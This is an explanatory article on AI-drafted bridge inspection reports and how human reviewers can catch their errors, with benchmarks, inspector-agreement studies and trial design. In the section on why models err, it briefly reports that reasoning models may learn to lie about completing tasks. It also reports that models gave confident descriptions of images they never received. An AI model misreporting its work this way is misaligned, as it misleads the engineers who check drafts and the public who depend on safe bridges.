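# Human Review of AI-Drafted Bridge Inspection Reports and Other Safety-Critical Engineering Documents

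## Bridge inspection reports and how AI drafts them

A bridge inspection report describes a bridge's condition at the time of inspection. Highway agencies use these reports to decide which bridges to repair, restrict to lighter vehicles or close. Inspectors have traditionally written them from notes, sketches, measurements and photographs. In the last few years, researchers and software firms have built drafting systems, which combine an AI model with prompts, retrieved documents and other software to draft the report. A qualified person then has to check the draft against the evidence. How hard this check is depends on what the report contains, who inspected the bridge and which parts the model wrote.

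### From the bridge to the national inventory

The running example is an invented bridge with three spans and five steel girders. It stands on two piers in a river and carries a major state highway. An inspection team returns with 60 photographs, measurements and several pages of notes. The draft report contains 120 checkable statements, meaning claims that a person could confirm or refute against that material.

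The National Bridge Inspection Standards (23 CFR Part 650, Subpart C) govern inspections of US highway bridges more than 20 feet long on public roads. Routine inspections are usually at most 24 months apart, according to the copy of the subpart at CustomsMobile. The current text of *Inspection procedures* in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, requires a team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection. A licensed engineer can qualify as team leader with six months of inspection experience, and a person without a degree or licence can qualify with five years. Both must also complete an approved training course. So at least one trained person has seen the whole bridge and can draw on memories of it that a drafting system lacks.

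The team's first product is the field record. Crisan, writing for the software vendor Bentley, describes the traditional version as hand-measured cracks, pencil sketches, notes and photographs. On the invented bridge, water from a leaking deck joint has rusted the end of girder 4 above Pier 2. The rust has thinned the web, the girder's vertical plate, from half an inch to three-eighths of an inch along a length of 14 inches. Someone writes this down and takes pictures. Sixty photographs is not unusual for a report. For *BridgeEQA*, Varghese, Gao and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 Vermont inspection reports and counted about 48 photographs in each, after leaving out reports with fewer than 20. The Vermont inspectors had linked their written descriptions to particular photographs. In *Enhance Bridge Image Attribution Through Automated Post Image Processing*, however, Attanayake, Battu and colleagues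 (2026) found that Michigan's transportation department stores thousands of inspection images with limited descriptions and inconsistent file names.

For bridges on the National Highway System, the network of major roads, the standards also require element-level data, which show how much of each part is in each condition. The team might record 1,130 of the invented bridge's 1,200 feet of girder as good, 60 as fair and 10 as poor.

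Then come the condition ratings. The inspector gives each main component one digit: 9 is excellent, 8 very good, 7 good, 6 satisfactory, 5 fair, 4 poor, 3 serious, 2 critical, 1 imminent failure and 0 failed. The digit measures deterioration and not design. An old bridge with a low load capacity but little decay can score very well, as TxDOT's *Definition of Condition Ratings*, from the Texas Department of Transportation's manual, explains. The same manual calls the ratings objective, though inspectors often differ by a point. The invented bridge gets 6 for its deck, 5 for its superstructure (the girders and bracing) and 6 for its substructure (the piers and abutments). The lowest of the three sets the class of the whole bridge:

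$$C_{\text{bridge}} = \min(C_{\text{deck}},\, C_{\text{super}},\, C_{\text{sub}})$$

A result of 7 or more is good, 5 or 6 is fair, and 4 or less is poor. The invented bridge is therefore fair. In 2025, 43.7% of US bridges were good, 49.6% were fair, and 6.7% were poor (American Society of Civil Engineers [ASCE], 2026).

That digit affects how often the bridge is inspected. If any component is rated 3 or below, the inspection interval generally drops to 12 months. If every component is rated 6 or above and the bridge meets several other conditions, the state may extend the interval to 48 months. A draft that changed the girders' rating from 5 to 6 could therefore double the time until the next routine inspection.

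The narrative explains the ratings. Texas requires written comments for any rating of 7 or lower, according to TxDOT's *Chapter 5*, so all three of the invented bridge's ratings would need comments in that state. The report also recommends repairs, which for this bridge are a new joint seal, followed by cleaning and painting the girder end. Agencies report critical findings, which are defects that need immediate action, sooner than the full report. For the most serious kinds on major roads, the agency must notify the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) within 24 hours.

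Federal rules then require agencies to check inspection reports. eCFR's *Definitions* describes quality control as procedures intended to keep inspections at or above a specified level. Quality assurance uses sampling and other measures to verify that those procedures are adequate. The agency must document who reviews inspection reports, how extensively and how often, and must address what the reviews find. The reviewer cannot be the person who completed the original report. TxDOT's *Quality Control/Quality Assurance Program* describes a Texas programme that runs from preparation before the inspection to the repairs afterwards. The federal rule sets no minimum catch rate (the share of errors a review finds).

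The finished report names the team leader responsible for it, and state law determines whether an engineer must also seal it. The agency then has about three months to enter changes in its inventory, which it submits to FHWA every year. The inventory's format is changing, and FHWA's *National Bridge Inventory (NBI)* offers a tool for converting records from the old Coding Guide to the new specifications. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) must finish its conversion by March 2028. TxDOT's *Recording Condition Ratings* lists separate ratings for bearings, joints and railings in the new format, so the leaking joint would get its own rating.

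Japan's Road Act requires a close-up visual inspection of every road bridge every five years, while the US rules require inspection within arm's length mainly for steel members whose failure could bring a bridge down. Japanese inspectors pair a photograph of the damage with a short written note, the *shoken*, which names the member, the damage, its severity and the recommended action. They also grade the damage from a to e. Yasuno (2026) gathered 10,789 such pairs for *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*. These pairs are very nearly in the form needed to train an image-describing model, which may help explain why so much of the research comes from Japan.

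### How a drafting system produces text

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Yasuno started with LLaVA-1.5, an open model with the usual design. An image encoder divides the photograph into small squares and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers representing what the square looks like. A small connecting network translates these vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the image vectors and an instruction, such as "describe the damage", and repeatedly predicts the next piece of a word until the description is complete. Yasuno trained the model further on up to 4,000 Japanese pairs so that its predictions followed inspectors' vocabulary.

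This design has two weaknesses. The first is low resolution. Most such encoders shrink an image to 224 or 336 pixels on a side, according to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), which deals with wind turbine blades. If a photograph shows ten feet of girder, each pixel in a 336-pixel image covers about a third of an inch, and a fine crack disappears before the image reaches the language model. Cutting the photograph into tiles reduces this problem but requires more processing. The second weakness is that the model produces likely text, and no step checks the finished sentence against the steel. *From Pixels to Semantics*, a 2026 paper on drone inspection, warns that the resulting false descriptions are difficult to validate automatically.

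Retrieval gives the model documents to write from. Software cuts manuals and past reports into passages, and a second model turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the system needs the definition of a rating of 5, the software converts the question too and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure is cosine distance,

$$D(q,c) = 1 - \frac{E(q)\cdot E(c)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(c)\rVert}$$

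where $E(q)$ is the vector of the question and $E(c)$ that of the passage. A distance of 0 means that the two point the same way. The closest passages go into the prompt. *Training-Free Tunnel Defect Inspection and Engineering Interpretation via Visual Recalibration* (2026) locates the benefit in traceability and agreement with standards, and not in replacing engineers.

*Edge-Based Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Autonomous FHWA Bridge Inspection Compliance* (Darji and Darji, 2026) describes BridgeGuard, a research system built to run without an internet connection. The model looks up a bridge's ratings in the inventory, searches the federal Coding Guide, flags any component rated 4 or below and writes a compliance summary that cites the guide. The results need careful interpretation. Splitting the guide at a fixed length kept only 28.4% of passages intact, because it separated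 rating codes from their definitions, while splitting it at its own item headings kept 94.2% intact. Even so, on 20 test questions the five nearest passages contained only 57.5% of the relevant material.

Darji and Darji report 99.77% accuracy in identifying structurally deficient bridges in Delaware. That figure is little evidence of the model's judgement, because the lookup software attaches a note to each low rating that it violates the threshold. The model therefore receives the answer along with the data, and a plain rule-based program did equally well. The data also look wrong. Darji and Darji count 483 of Delaware's 874 bridges (55%) as deficient in 2023, whereas ASCE puts the state's share of poor bridges at 1.1% in 2025, under what should be the same definition. In addition, the new specifications are replacing the guide that BridgeGuard searches, so the system can quote a rule accurately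 even though the rule is outdated.

### Where models enter the process

The AI use closest to everyday practice is transcribing and tidying notes. InspectMind's *Bridge Inspection Template* advertises a product that turns speech into text, sorts photographs by element and generates a report, and it claims "80% time saved". The inspector dictates the notes, then reviews and sends the report. InspectMind states that its AI only rewrites what the inspector recorded and adds no findings. That is the intended behaviour, but a rewrite can still lose a measurement or attach it to the wrong girder. AssetIntel, another vendor, sells inspection software with a chatbot that edits notes and checks reports for errors.

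AI tools that describe bridge photographs have reached the prototype stage. Microsoft's *AssetIntel powers better bridge inspections with AI* describes a prototype that used the GPT-4o model to analyse bridge images and write responses. In Michigan, Attanayake and colleagues got good descriptions from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but judged both unsuitable for identifying bridge components. The models hallucinated, gave different answers on different runs and could not accurately mark where components were. Both date from late 2025, so these findings may not hold for their successors. The team preferred specialised image software, which outlines components and damage but writes no prose, and recommended pilot projects in which people validate the output. *Bridge Inspection Using Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* reached a similar conclusion after professional inspectors field-tested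 an augmented-reality app. It rates automatic crack measurement as not very usable on its own and favours letting the inspector guide it.

Published evidence suggests that using AI to propose condition ratings is still a research topic. Varghese and colleagues wrote 2,200 questions about their Vermont bridges and required the model to return an answer, a rating and the supporting photographs. Their own method first maps how the photographs relate, such as when one is a close-up of a bearing visible in another. The model then uses the map to open the photographs it needs instead of processing all 48 at once. Citing photographs suits report drafting well because a reviewer can open them, but some of the models cited photographs that did not exist.

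AI interpretation of test data is at an even earlier stage. In *Automated Interpretation of Non-Destructive Evaluation Contour Maps Using Large Language Models*, Darji, Liao and Liao (2025) gave nine models five maps of a Mississippi bridge, made from radar, electrical and acoustic tests that look for corrosion and hidden cracks in concrete. Five models, including two of the original nine, then each combined the four best sets of descriptions into a summary with maintenance recommendations. The researchers and one expert scored the texts for qualities such as relevance and coverage. The study shows that models can write about such maps, but it covered only one bridge and made no comparison against concrete cores, so it leaves open whether an engineer could act on the texts. *Bridge monitoring data analysis and automated report generation* (2026) presents a system that writes monitoring reports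 for permanent sensors, and notes that full automation has not yet been achieved.

Research on writing the narrative with language models goes back at least to 2023. Aoshima and Miyauchi (2023), in *A study on the efficiency of bridge inspection report preparation*, found such models effective in streamlining report writing in Japan. The commercial products above now do a form of this from dictated notes. Evidence for the different task of writing the narrative directly from photographs and measurements comes from papers and prototypes.

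In Yasuno's system for recommending repairs, the model only describes the damage. Software extracts the member, severity, location and extent from the description, and fixed rules, which engineers can inspect and change, turn these into one of five priority levels. A separate check withholds the score when the description is too poor to use. A sound recommendation also needs the cause, since new paint will not last on girder 4 while the joint above it leaks. *Encoding Invisible Causation for Bridge Diagnostic Agents* (2026) describes a research model that infers why damage occurred. Firms do use AI for a related task. ASCE reports that the engineering company HDR uses models trained on the national inventory to forecast how bridges will deteriorate and what different repair plans would cost, and engineers decide what to do with the forecasts.

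State agencies have mostly been preparing to use AI. Roads & Bridges' *Oklahoma Adopts AI and Cloud Technology to Manage Bridges* (2025) reported that Oklahoma moved 30 years of inspection records into a cloud database so that staff can query them. The Illinois Department of Transportation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies for Data-Driven Bridge Management* (2026), a $220,000 project, will review products and other states' practice until May 2028 and may lead to a policy. Neither project involves an agency routinely issuing AI-drafted reports. Consultants may well be issuing such reports using commercial tools, but public evidence of how often they do is lacking.

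### Hallucination, omission and human review

A hallucination is a statement in a draft that the evidence given to the model does not support. The draft for the invented bridge would contain one if it mentioned a cracked weld on girder 2 that no note or photograph shows. "No cracks in girder 2" would also be a hallucination if nobody recorded checking for them, even if the girder turned out to be sound. If the inspector misread the gauge and the draft repeats the wrong thickness, the report contains an error, but the model has not hallucinated because the field record supports the statement.

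An omission is a relevant fact in the evidence that the draft leaves out. If the notes mention a bearing that has rusted solid and the draft does not, a reviewer could check all 120 statements in the draft, find every one correct and still miss the bearing. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the notes and the 60 photographs and check that the relevant facts in them appear in the draft.

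Human review means that a qualified person compares the draft with the evidence and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking that the draft makes sense is not enough, because a hallucinated weld crack can sound as plausible as a real one. On the invented bridge, two people would normally have a chance to catch the false crack. The team leader stood under girder 2 and may remember it. The quality control reviewer may never have visited the bridge and can catch the error only by checking the field record.

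## The errors AI makes in inspection work

The table sorts errors by the work a reviewer must do to find them, since different errors require looking in different places. The examples and consequences are hypothetical, based on the invented bridge, and are not reported incidents.

| Error | Example | How a reviewer finds it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented defect | A cracked weld on girder 2 | Look for a note or photograph behind the statement | A needless lane closure and special inspection |
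| Missed defect | No mention of the bearing that has rusted solid | Go through the notes and photographs, then look for each defect in the draft | The girder pushes against the pier each time it expands in the heat |
| Wrong place | Girder 4's rust appears above Pier 1 instead of Pier 2 | Trace the photograph to its position on the bridge | A crew cleans and paints the wrong girder end |
| Wrong count or measurement | "3/8 inch of web lost", when 3/8 inch remains | Check the number, its unit and what it measures | An engineer assumes a web 1/8 inch thick and bans heavy trucks |
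| Wrong severity | A superstructure rating of 6 instead of 5 | Apply the rating definitions to the evidence | The next routine inspection may come after four years instead of two |
| Wrong code citation | A definition from the old Coding Guide in a record under the new specifications | Open the current edition at the cited item | The rating rests on outdated criteria |
| Text carried over from an earlier report | "Joint at Pier 2 is watertight", copied from two years ago | Compare the earlier report, then look for evidence from this inspection | The leak continues and the girder keeps rusting |
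| Unsupported recommendation | "Replace girder 4", when the evidence supports cleaning and painting | Check that the damage and its cause justify the work | The state pays for a new girder it does not need |

A reviewer can look at the right photograph and still miss some of these errors. The photograph of the rust "above Pier 1" will show rust on a girder end, but it may not show which pier is underneath. The reviewer has to confirm that from the notes, the file name or the inspector's memory. The error in the web measurement is also easy to miss, because three-eighths of an inch does appear in the notes, and a reviewer who searched for the number would find it and might check no further. Carried-over text is probably the most convincing error, because an inspector wrote it and it used to be true.

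Researchers who study image descriptions usually classify errors differently. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations, which are classed as invented content, wrongly described content, misread text, miscounting or other errors. Participants mark the exact characters in a response that are false. This method can flag an invented crack but not an omitted bearing, because an omission leaves no characters to mark. Finding outdated citations and carried-over text also requires documents other than the image.

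### What models get wrong in images

AI models now seem to invent objects only rarely when describing ordinary photographs. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which compares a decade of image-describing models, reports very few invented objects in recent models' descriptions and many more in earlier ones. This may not hold for photographs of bridges, where a stain or a shadow can look a lot like a crack.

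AI models still misjudge positions and miscount objects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam above them. Errors of visual perception made up about 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths alone accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting for 23%. Many wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element, which is easy to overlook. An AI model labelled the causes, so the shares are approximate. The test also includes only tasks that at least one model failed during development, so the results show which weaknesses remain in current models, not how often those models make mistakes in ordinary use.

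*CivilBench* is closer to engineering. Yuan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CivilBench*, tested 17 models on 972 samples. For 286 of these, the model received an image of a structure and chose one of four answers about, for example, the amount of damage, the material or the affected part. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 60.49% right, and the average was 48.13%. Blind guessing would get 25%. If a model answered some questions from the image and guessed blindly at the rest, the share $k$ that it answered from the image would be

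$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{1 - 0.25}$$

where $s$ is its score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, $k$ is about 47%. The true share is probably lower, since a model can often rule out one or two options before guessing.

The models averaged 81% on another 401 questions, which covered hazards, causes, repairs and whether a text matched an image. Yuan and colleagues suggest that general knowledge helped here, which is slightly odd because they had tried to discard every question that a model could answer without the image. Whatever explains the gap, a sensible account of why steel rusts in a draft report is poor evidence that the model counted the rusted girders correctly.

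*CivilBench*'s score for ranking severity is lower still, at 37.78% for the best model. Each of the 90 questions uses records from tables, with values such as earthquake magnitude or financial loss. The model sees four records with known values and must pick the highest and lowest of three new ones. There are six possible answers, so guessing would score about 17%. The average score was 24%, which is not much better. This is good evidence that the models struggled to infer a ranking from a few examples, but the task involved no photographs of damage, so it is weak evidence about whether they would call girder 4's rust minor or severe.

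For *DefectBench*, a test on building facades, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?*, ran 18 models on a set of 487 images. They scored several tasks with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's findings that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the real defects that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both parts are high. The best model scored 0.84 at naming the types of damage in an image. Drawing a box around each defect was much harder, and the best score there was 0.4226, from a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. Its precision was 0.36 and its recall 0.53, so almost two-thirds of its boxes were wrong and almost half of the defects had no correct box. (The formula gives 0.43 for these two values. The small difference may come from how the researchers averaged.)

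In these tests, a box normally counts as correct only if its overlap with the expert's box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Drawing boxes has no fixed chance level, but a random box would rarely meet that threshold around a thin crack, so chance is close to zero. The test is also stricter than a bridge report, which needs a location such as "girder 4, above Pier 2" rather than coordinates. The same Gemini model scored 0.84 when it described in words how defects related to each other, such as cracks spreading from a patch of broken concrete. Its score of 0.42 for boxes therefore probably overstates how often a written location would be wrong.

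Zhong and colleagues also measured counting error as the average gap between the model's count and the true count. In their text, Claude Opus 4.1 has a near-perfect gap of 0.06 for cracks, but in their results table the gap is 1.12, or more than one crack per image. The table's figure is more believable because every other model in the table has a gap of at least 0.6 for cracks.

All the models in these two tests have successors. The best evidence for a newer model on related material comes from *HighwayVerse* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on photographs of road surfaces, guardrails, drains and other highway equipment. A model gets credit for choosing the right repair only if it has already correctly judged whether there is a defect, named it, and answered at least one of three questions about its location, appearance and risk. A model would seldom get all these steps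 right by guessing. GPT-6.1-Terra got them right for 58.48% of 1,934 records, compared with 53.21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44.98% for the much older GPT-4o.

Most of GPT-6.1-Terra's failures came at the first step, deciding whether a photograph showed a defect. It was right for 75% of the photographs taken from the ground and 67% of those taken by drones. Once it had named the defect, it usually chose the right repair. Its score may be too high, though, because Yang and colleagues used the same model to write the questions and answer options from inspectors' records. People reviewed them afterwards, but the model may still have recognised its own correct options more easily.

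### From one photograph to a whole bridge

A bridge report draws on dozens of photographs, but when Varghese and colleagues tested three 2025 models on their Vermont bridges, the proposed ratings generally got worse as the number of photographs grew. They attribute this to language models' known tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long input. Their qualitative analysis traced most wrong ratings to citations of irrelevant or non-existent photographs. A reviewer can quickly catch a non-existent photograph because the file won't open, but to catch an irrelevant one, they have to look at the picture and know what it should show.

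Varghese and colleagues count a proposed rating as close if it is within one point of the inspector's. This is reasonable because inspectors' own ratings vary, but it makes a high score easier to get. Most ratings in their data were 5, 6 or 7, so a program that ignored the photographs and always answered 6 would be within one point for all of those bridges. It would miss the few bridges in bad condition, which matter most.

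Test data can produce errors that are harder to see. Darji and colleagues published two sample texts about the same Mississippi bridge deck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified three areas of concern, at 0 to 50 feet, 80 to 100 feet and 220 to 250 feet along the deck. ChatGPT-4's summary of four models' findings, including Claude's, put the main areas of concern at 50 to 80 feet and 160 to 200 feet, neither of which Claude had flagged. The summary also contradicts itself on electrical resistivity, treating high values as a sign of defects in one line and as a good sign in the next. (Low resistivity is the usual warning, because it can mean a higher risk of corrosion.)

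Both models still received the top overall mark of 5. The scorers had no reference answers for where the deck was damaged. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may read the maps better. The scoring problem would be the same for any model, because a repair crew could go to different parts of the deck depending on which of two well-written texts it followed.

### Why models produce these errors

One cause is that many tests reward guessing. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, and that a wrong answer and "I cannot tell" both earn nothing. A model with a 25% chance of being right then gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing, and loses nothing. If a wrong answer instead cost $\lambda$ points, guessing would pay only when the chance $p$ of being right satisfied

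$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

If a test deducts nine points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. *CivilBench* and *HighwayVerse* have no such penalty. Both require the letter of one option and mark any other response wrong, so a model that admits it cannot tell scores worse on average than one that guesses.

Training can have the same effect. OpenAI's August 2025 launch post, *Introducing GPT-5*, acknowledges that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task, or to be overconfident about an uncertain answer, because training rewards them for it. Current models still rarely decline to answer. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, only 4% of wrong answers gave nothing definite. For a bridge report, the penalty for a wrong answer should clearly be above zero, because a made-up thickness could end up in a strength calculation, while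 "thickness not recorded" only requires the reviewer to phone the inspector.

Measurement from images is a separate problem, and part of it is geometry. If a camera faces a surface squarely, the real width $w$ of a crack is

$$w = \frac{nZ}{f}$$

where $n$ is the crack's width in pixels, $Z$ is the distance to the surface and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f = 3{,}000$, a crack two pixels wide is 0.04 inches across at a distance of five feet and 0.08 inches at ten feet. An ordinary photograph doesn't record the distance. Without a ruler or an object of known size in the picture, the model has to rely on what such cracks usually look like.

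Other measurements can't be taken from a photograph. Measuring the remaining thickness of girder 4's web requires a gauge or calipers. One of the Vermont reports describes concrete worn away to a depth of about 15 inches at the base of an abutment, and a photograph taken from the front could show the damage but not its depth. A model that gives a figure in such a case is either copying it from the notes or making it up, and a reviewer can't tell which from the finished sentence.

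Longer reasoning does not help AI much with visual tasks. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at high and low reasoning effort and measured the share of groups of similar tasks that it solved every time. At low effort, that share was 42 percentage points lower on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 points lower on visual ones. More reasoning may therefore improve the arithmetic in a draft report much more than the model's reading of the photographs.

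AI models make errors when an input is missing and they write as if they had it. OpenAI tested this in 2025 by removing the images from a set of questions about charts. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the absent images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both models are now old, so the figures don't describe current models, but they show how much this behaviour can differ between two models from the same company. An agency should not assume that a new model is free of it.

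*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) includes a question about what was visible in an image that the models never received. GPT-5, with reasoning switched on, answered "a person's arm", and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall. The prompt pushed the models to answer by offering four options and demanding a single phrase, and this one example doesn't show how often models invent details. In a case more worrying for reviewers, reported in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), GPT-5-mini received a blank image in place of a chest X-ray. It described visual details that it could not have seen and still reached the correct diagnosis, probably from the accompanying text.

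In a bridge report, the equivalent error would be a correct superstructure rating of 5 supported by a description of photographs that never uploaded. A reviewer who agreed with the rating might not check the description. Losing a few photographs may be worse than losing all 60, because the remaining files give the model enough context to write something plausible about the missing ones.

Missing documents can also cause errors. BridgeGuard's search missed much of the relevant material, so a drafting system like it could cite the wrong rule because it never retrieved the right one. Adding documents can fix some errors but introduce others. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini some relevant formulas for the severity-ranking questions and then added web search. The search raised its score from 36% to 47%, correcting 20 answers but making 10 correct ones wrong.

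Finally, an early mistake can affect everything after it, because the model builds on the text it has already written. In *DefectBench*, the models answered a series of questions in one conversation, and Zhong and colleagues observed that a wrong damage type in an early answer could reappear later, attached to a correctly placed box. They illustrate this with one model and give no rate. On the invented bridge, a draft that confused the two piers in its first paragraph might go on to put the joint, the bearing and the rust in the wrong place. The reviewer would then read several false statements that look more reliable because they agree with each other.

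A draft can also contradict itself. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that even the newest models it covers sometimes state a count that doesn't match the number of items they list. An inspection draft with this error might report four cracked welds but describe only three. The mismatch at least alerts the reviewer to a problem. The same paper found that some errors about particular objects recur when the model is run again, so a second draft that reports the same crack doesn't independently confirm that the crack exists.

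### Why a test score is not an error rate for a report

Drafting a report differs from answering *CivilBench*'s four-option questions, so a 60% score doesn't imply that 48 of the 120 statements in the invented bridge's draft would be false. A drafting system has the inspector's notes as well as the images, and many of its statements only repeat the notes. It also selects what to mention, so it can leave out a defect that a multiple-choice question would have pointed to. Yuan and colleagues accept that multiple choice simplifies engineering practice, where explanations, evidence and uncertainty all matter.

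The expected number of false statements in the draft is

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{120} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that statement $i$ is false. Suppose that 100 statements come from the notes, each with a 1% chance of error, and 20 come from photographs, each with a 15% chance. The draft would then contain four false statements on average, one from the notes and three from the photographs. These rates are made up, and the published tests do not supply real ones. The sum also leaves out omissions entirely, because a missing statement has no $p_i$.

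Even a correct average would not show how the errors are spread. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, gave the right answer 97.8% of the time. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every task, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time. It did so for 92.4% of the task groups, because its errors were concentrated on a few tasks that it repeatedly got wrong. Errors in drafts may be concentrated in the same way. Two drafting systems could both average one false statement per report, even if one made a single error in almost every draft and the other made ten errors in one draft out of ten and none in the rest.

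## Testing a drafting system before use

To find out how often a drafting system is wrong, an agency has to compare the system's drafts with correct answers. Some answers are easy to get, such as the remaining thickness of a girder's web, which a gauge can measure. Condition ratings are harder, because no instrument measures them and trained inspectors looking at the same bridge often choose different numbers. So the agency first has to decide what it will count as a correct rating.

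### How much inspectors disagree

For FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten inspection tasks on seven bridges. In the routine inspections, they together gave each main component between four and five different ratings on average. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to the ratings and predicted that, for inspectors in general, 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. Varghese and colleagues justify their one-point tolerance by citing research that expert inspectors typically agree within a point, but on FHWA's figures about a third of ratings would be more than one point from the average.

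Averaging ratings from more inspectors does not fully solve the problem. The inspectors in FHWA's study avoided both ends of the scale, rating components in good condition too low and those in poor condition too high compared with the study's reference ratings. Averaging would keep this bias, so a bridge in poor condition would still be rated too high, which is dangerous.

Cracks are even harder to identify. In one close-up task, FHWA's inspectors made more than 300 inspections of details with small signs of cracking in the welds, and they correctly identified the cracking in 12 of those inspections. Seven inspectors made all 12 findings, and the other 37 made none.

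In *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) measured how well inspectors find cracks. They built a test frame at Purdue University that imitates a two-span, three-girder steel bridge, 25 feet above the ground. Thirty inspectors examined the painted steel up close from a lift, looking for 70 cracks between half an inch and 5⅜ inches long. On average, they took just over four hours and found 65% of the cracks. The best inspector found 86% and the worst 31%. They also reported an average of 90 cracks each in places with no known defect, including "possible" cracks that they wanted tested further. Inspectors who raised more false alarms did not find more real cracks.

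From these results, the researchers estimated that an inspector has a 50% chance of finding a crack one inch long and a 90% chance of finding one 5.5 inches long. The 5.5-inch estimate is uncertain because it lies slightly beyond the longest crack in the test, and the inspectors varied too much for the researchers to put a 95% confidence limit on it. It drops to 4.5 inches if three inspectors who did no better on long cracks than on short ones are excluded. All 30 inspectors missed one crack of 3¼ inches. Eleven of them had also looked from the ground, as in a routine inspection, and found only 4% of the cracks, though the girders' bottom flanges hid some of them. "No cracks observed" in a routine report is therefore weak evidence that a girder has no cracks.

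*Consistency of the New York State Bridge Inspection Program* (Agrawal, Washer and Gong, 2013) reports a more favourable result for condition ratings, with overall consistency above 90% among 21 teams sent to four bridges. However, New York's scale has codes for "not applicable" and "unknown", and inspectors probably agree more easily that a bridge lacks a part than on how badly a part has decayed. The study also measures consistency differently from FHWA, so the 90% doesn't contradict FHWA's 68%.

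Element-level quantities vary a lot. *Quality of element-level bridge inspection data* reports field trials in which the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 18% at best and usually above 50%. If inspectors of the invented bridge recorded an average of 60 feet of girder in fair condition, a coefficient of 50% would make figures of 30 and 90 feet unremarkable. Results vary even when inspectors use a gauge. Campbell, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, asked five inspectors to examine a severely corroded truss member and found significant differences in how they recorded its thickness. The quality of a measured reference answer therefore depends on the instructions on where and how to measure.

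Nepomuceno, Vardanega and colleagues (2023), in *Viability of bridge inspectors determining defect ratings using photographic images*, gave people roughly the task that a vision-language model faces. Ten participants, most with several years of inspection experience, each reviewed the photographs from a past inspection of one UK bridge. They found 67 of the 100 distinct defects that the on-site inspectors had recorded. For those 67, they chose the same severity as the inspectors 49% of the time and the same extent 33% of the time. On the two bridges with poorer photographs, they found less than 40% of the recorded defects. The paper concludes that remote inspectors were very unlikely to miss severe defects, which seems too generous, since the participants missed 22% of the defects with a severity of 3 or more out of 5.

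The on-site records also missed some defects that the remote inspectors listed. Nepomuceno and colleagues cite a comparison in which a second inspector visited each of 200 English bridges. Nearly 30% of the defects that the second inspectors recorded had no match in the official reports. An agency that uses past reports as its reference answers will sometimes mark a model wrong for describing a real defect.

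### Running the trial

The agency should start by writing down the intended use. For the invented bridge, it might write, "The system turns dictated notes and photographs from routine inspections of steel girder bridges into a draft narrative. It does not propose ratings." A good trial result then applies to that task and that version of the system. It would be weak evidence of how the system performs on a concrete arch bridge, and the agency would have to repeat at least part of the trial if the model changed.

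Testers next need reference answers to check whether the draft matches the field record and whether it matches the bridge itself. If the notes give the web thickness as three-eighths of an inch, a careful reader can check the draft against them in seconds, but checking it against the bridge requires someone to go back with a gauge. Testing a system that only rewrites notes mostly requires reference answers based on the field record. Testing a system that interprets photographs requires both kinds, because its descriptions may contain findings that no inspector wrote down.

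The agency should measure where it can, for instance by using a dye or magnetic particle test to confirm a suspected surface crack. Where it can't, several experts should judge the same evidence without seeing the model's answer or each other's. In FHWA's study, for example, 22 teams searched a bridge deck for delamination, where the concrete has split into layers below the surface, mostly by dragging a chain over the deck and listening. FHWA had determined that about 19% of the deck was delaminated, and only five teams came within five percentage points of that. The areas marked by at least one team covered 69% of the deck, but those marked by five or more teams covered 21% and matched the locations on FHWA's map fairly well. Combining the teams' answers was therefore more accurate than relying on most of the teams alone. However, the researchers already had the true map, so another trial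 can't assume that five is the right threshold.

The experts also have to be properly qualified. In *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), a paper on battlefield medicine, two physicians and two medical students checked 88 labels. The physicians each accepted 69% of them, and the students accepted 93% to 94%. The students accepted 23 of the 30 labels that at least one physician had questioned. Junior engineers might likewise approve a draft's description of a bearing that a senior engineer would question.

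Even good experts disagree, so the agency needs to know how well a person would score on the same test. *3D-DefectBench* (2026), a study of flaws in computer-generated 3D objects, measured this. For each object, it held back one of two experts at random and scored that expert and the models against the other. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the held-back expert scored 0.519 for flaws in shape and the best model scored 0.403. The model's score was far below 1 but only 0.116 below the expert's. The same method would show whether a model's bridge ratings differ from the panel's more than another inspector's do.

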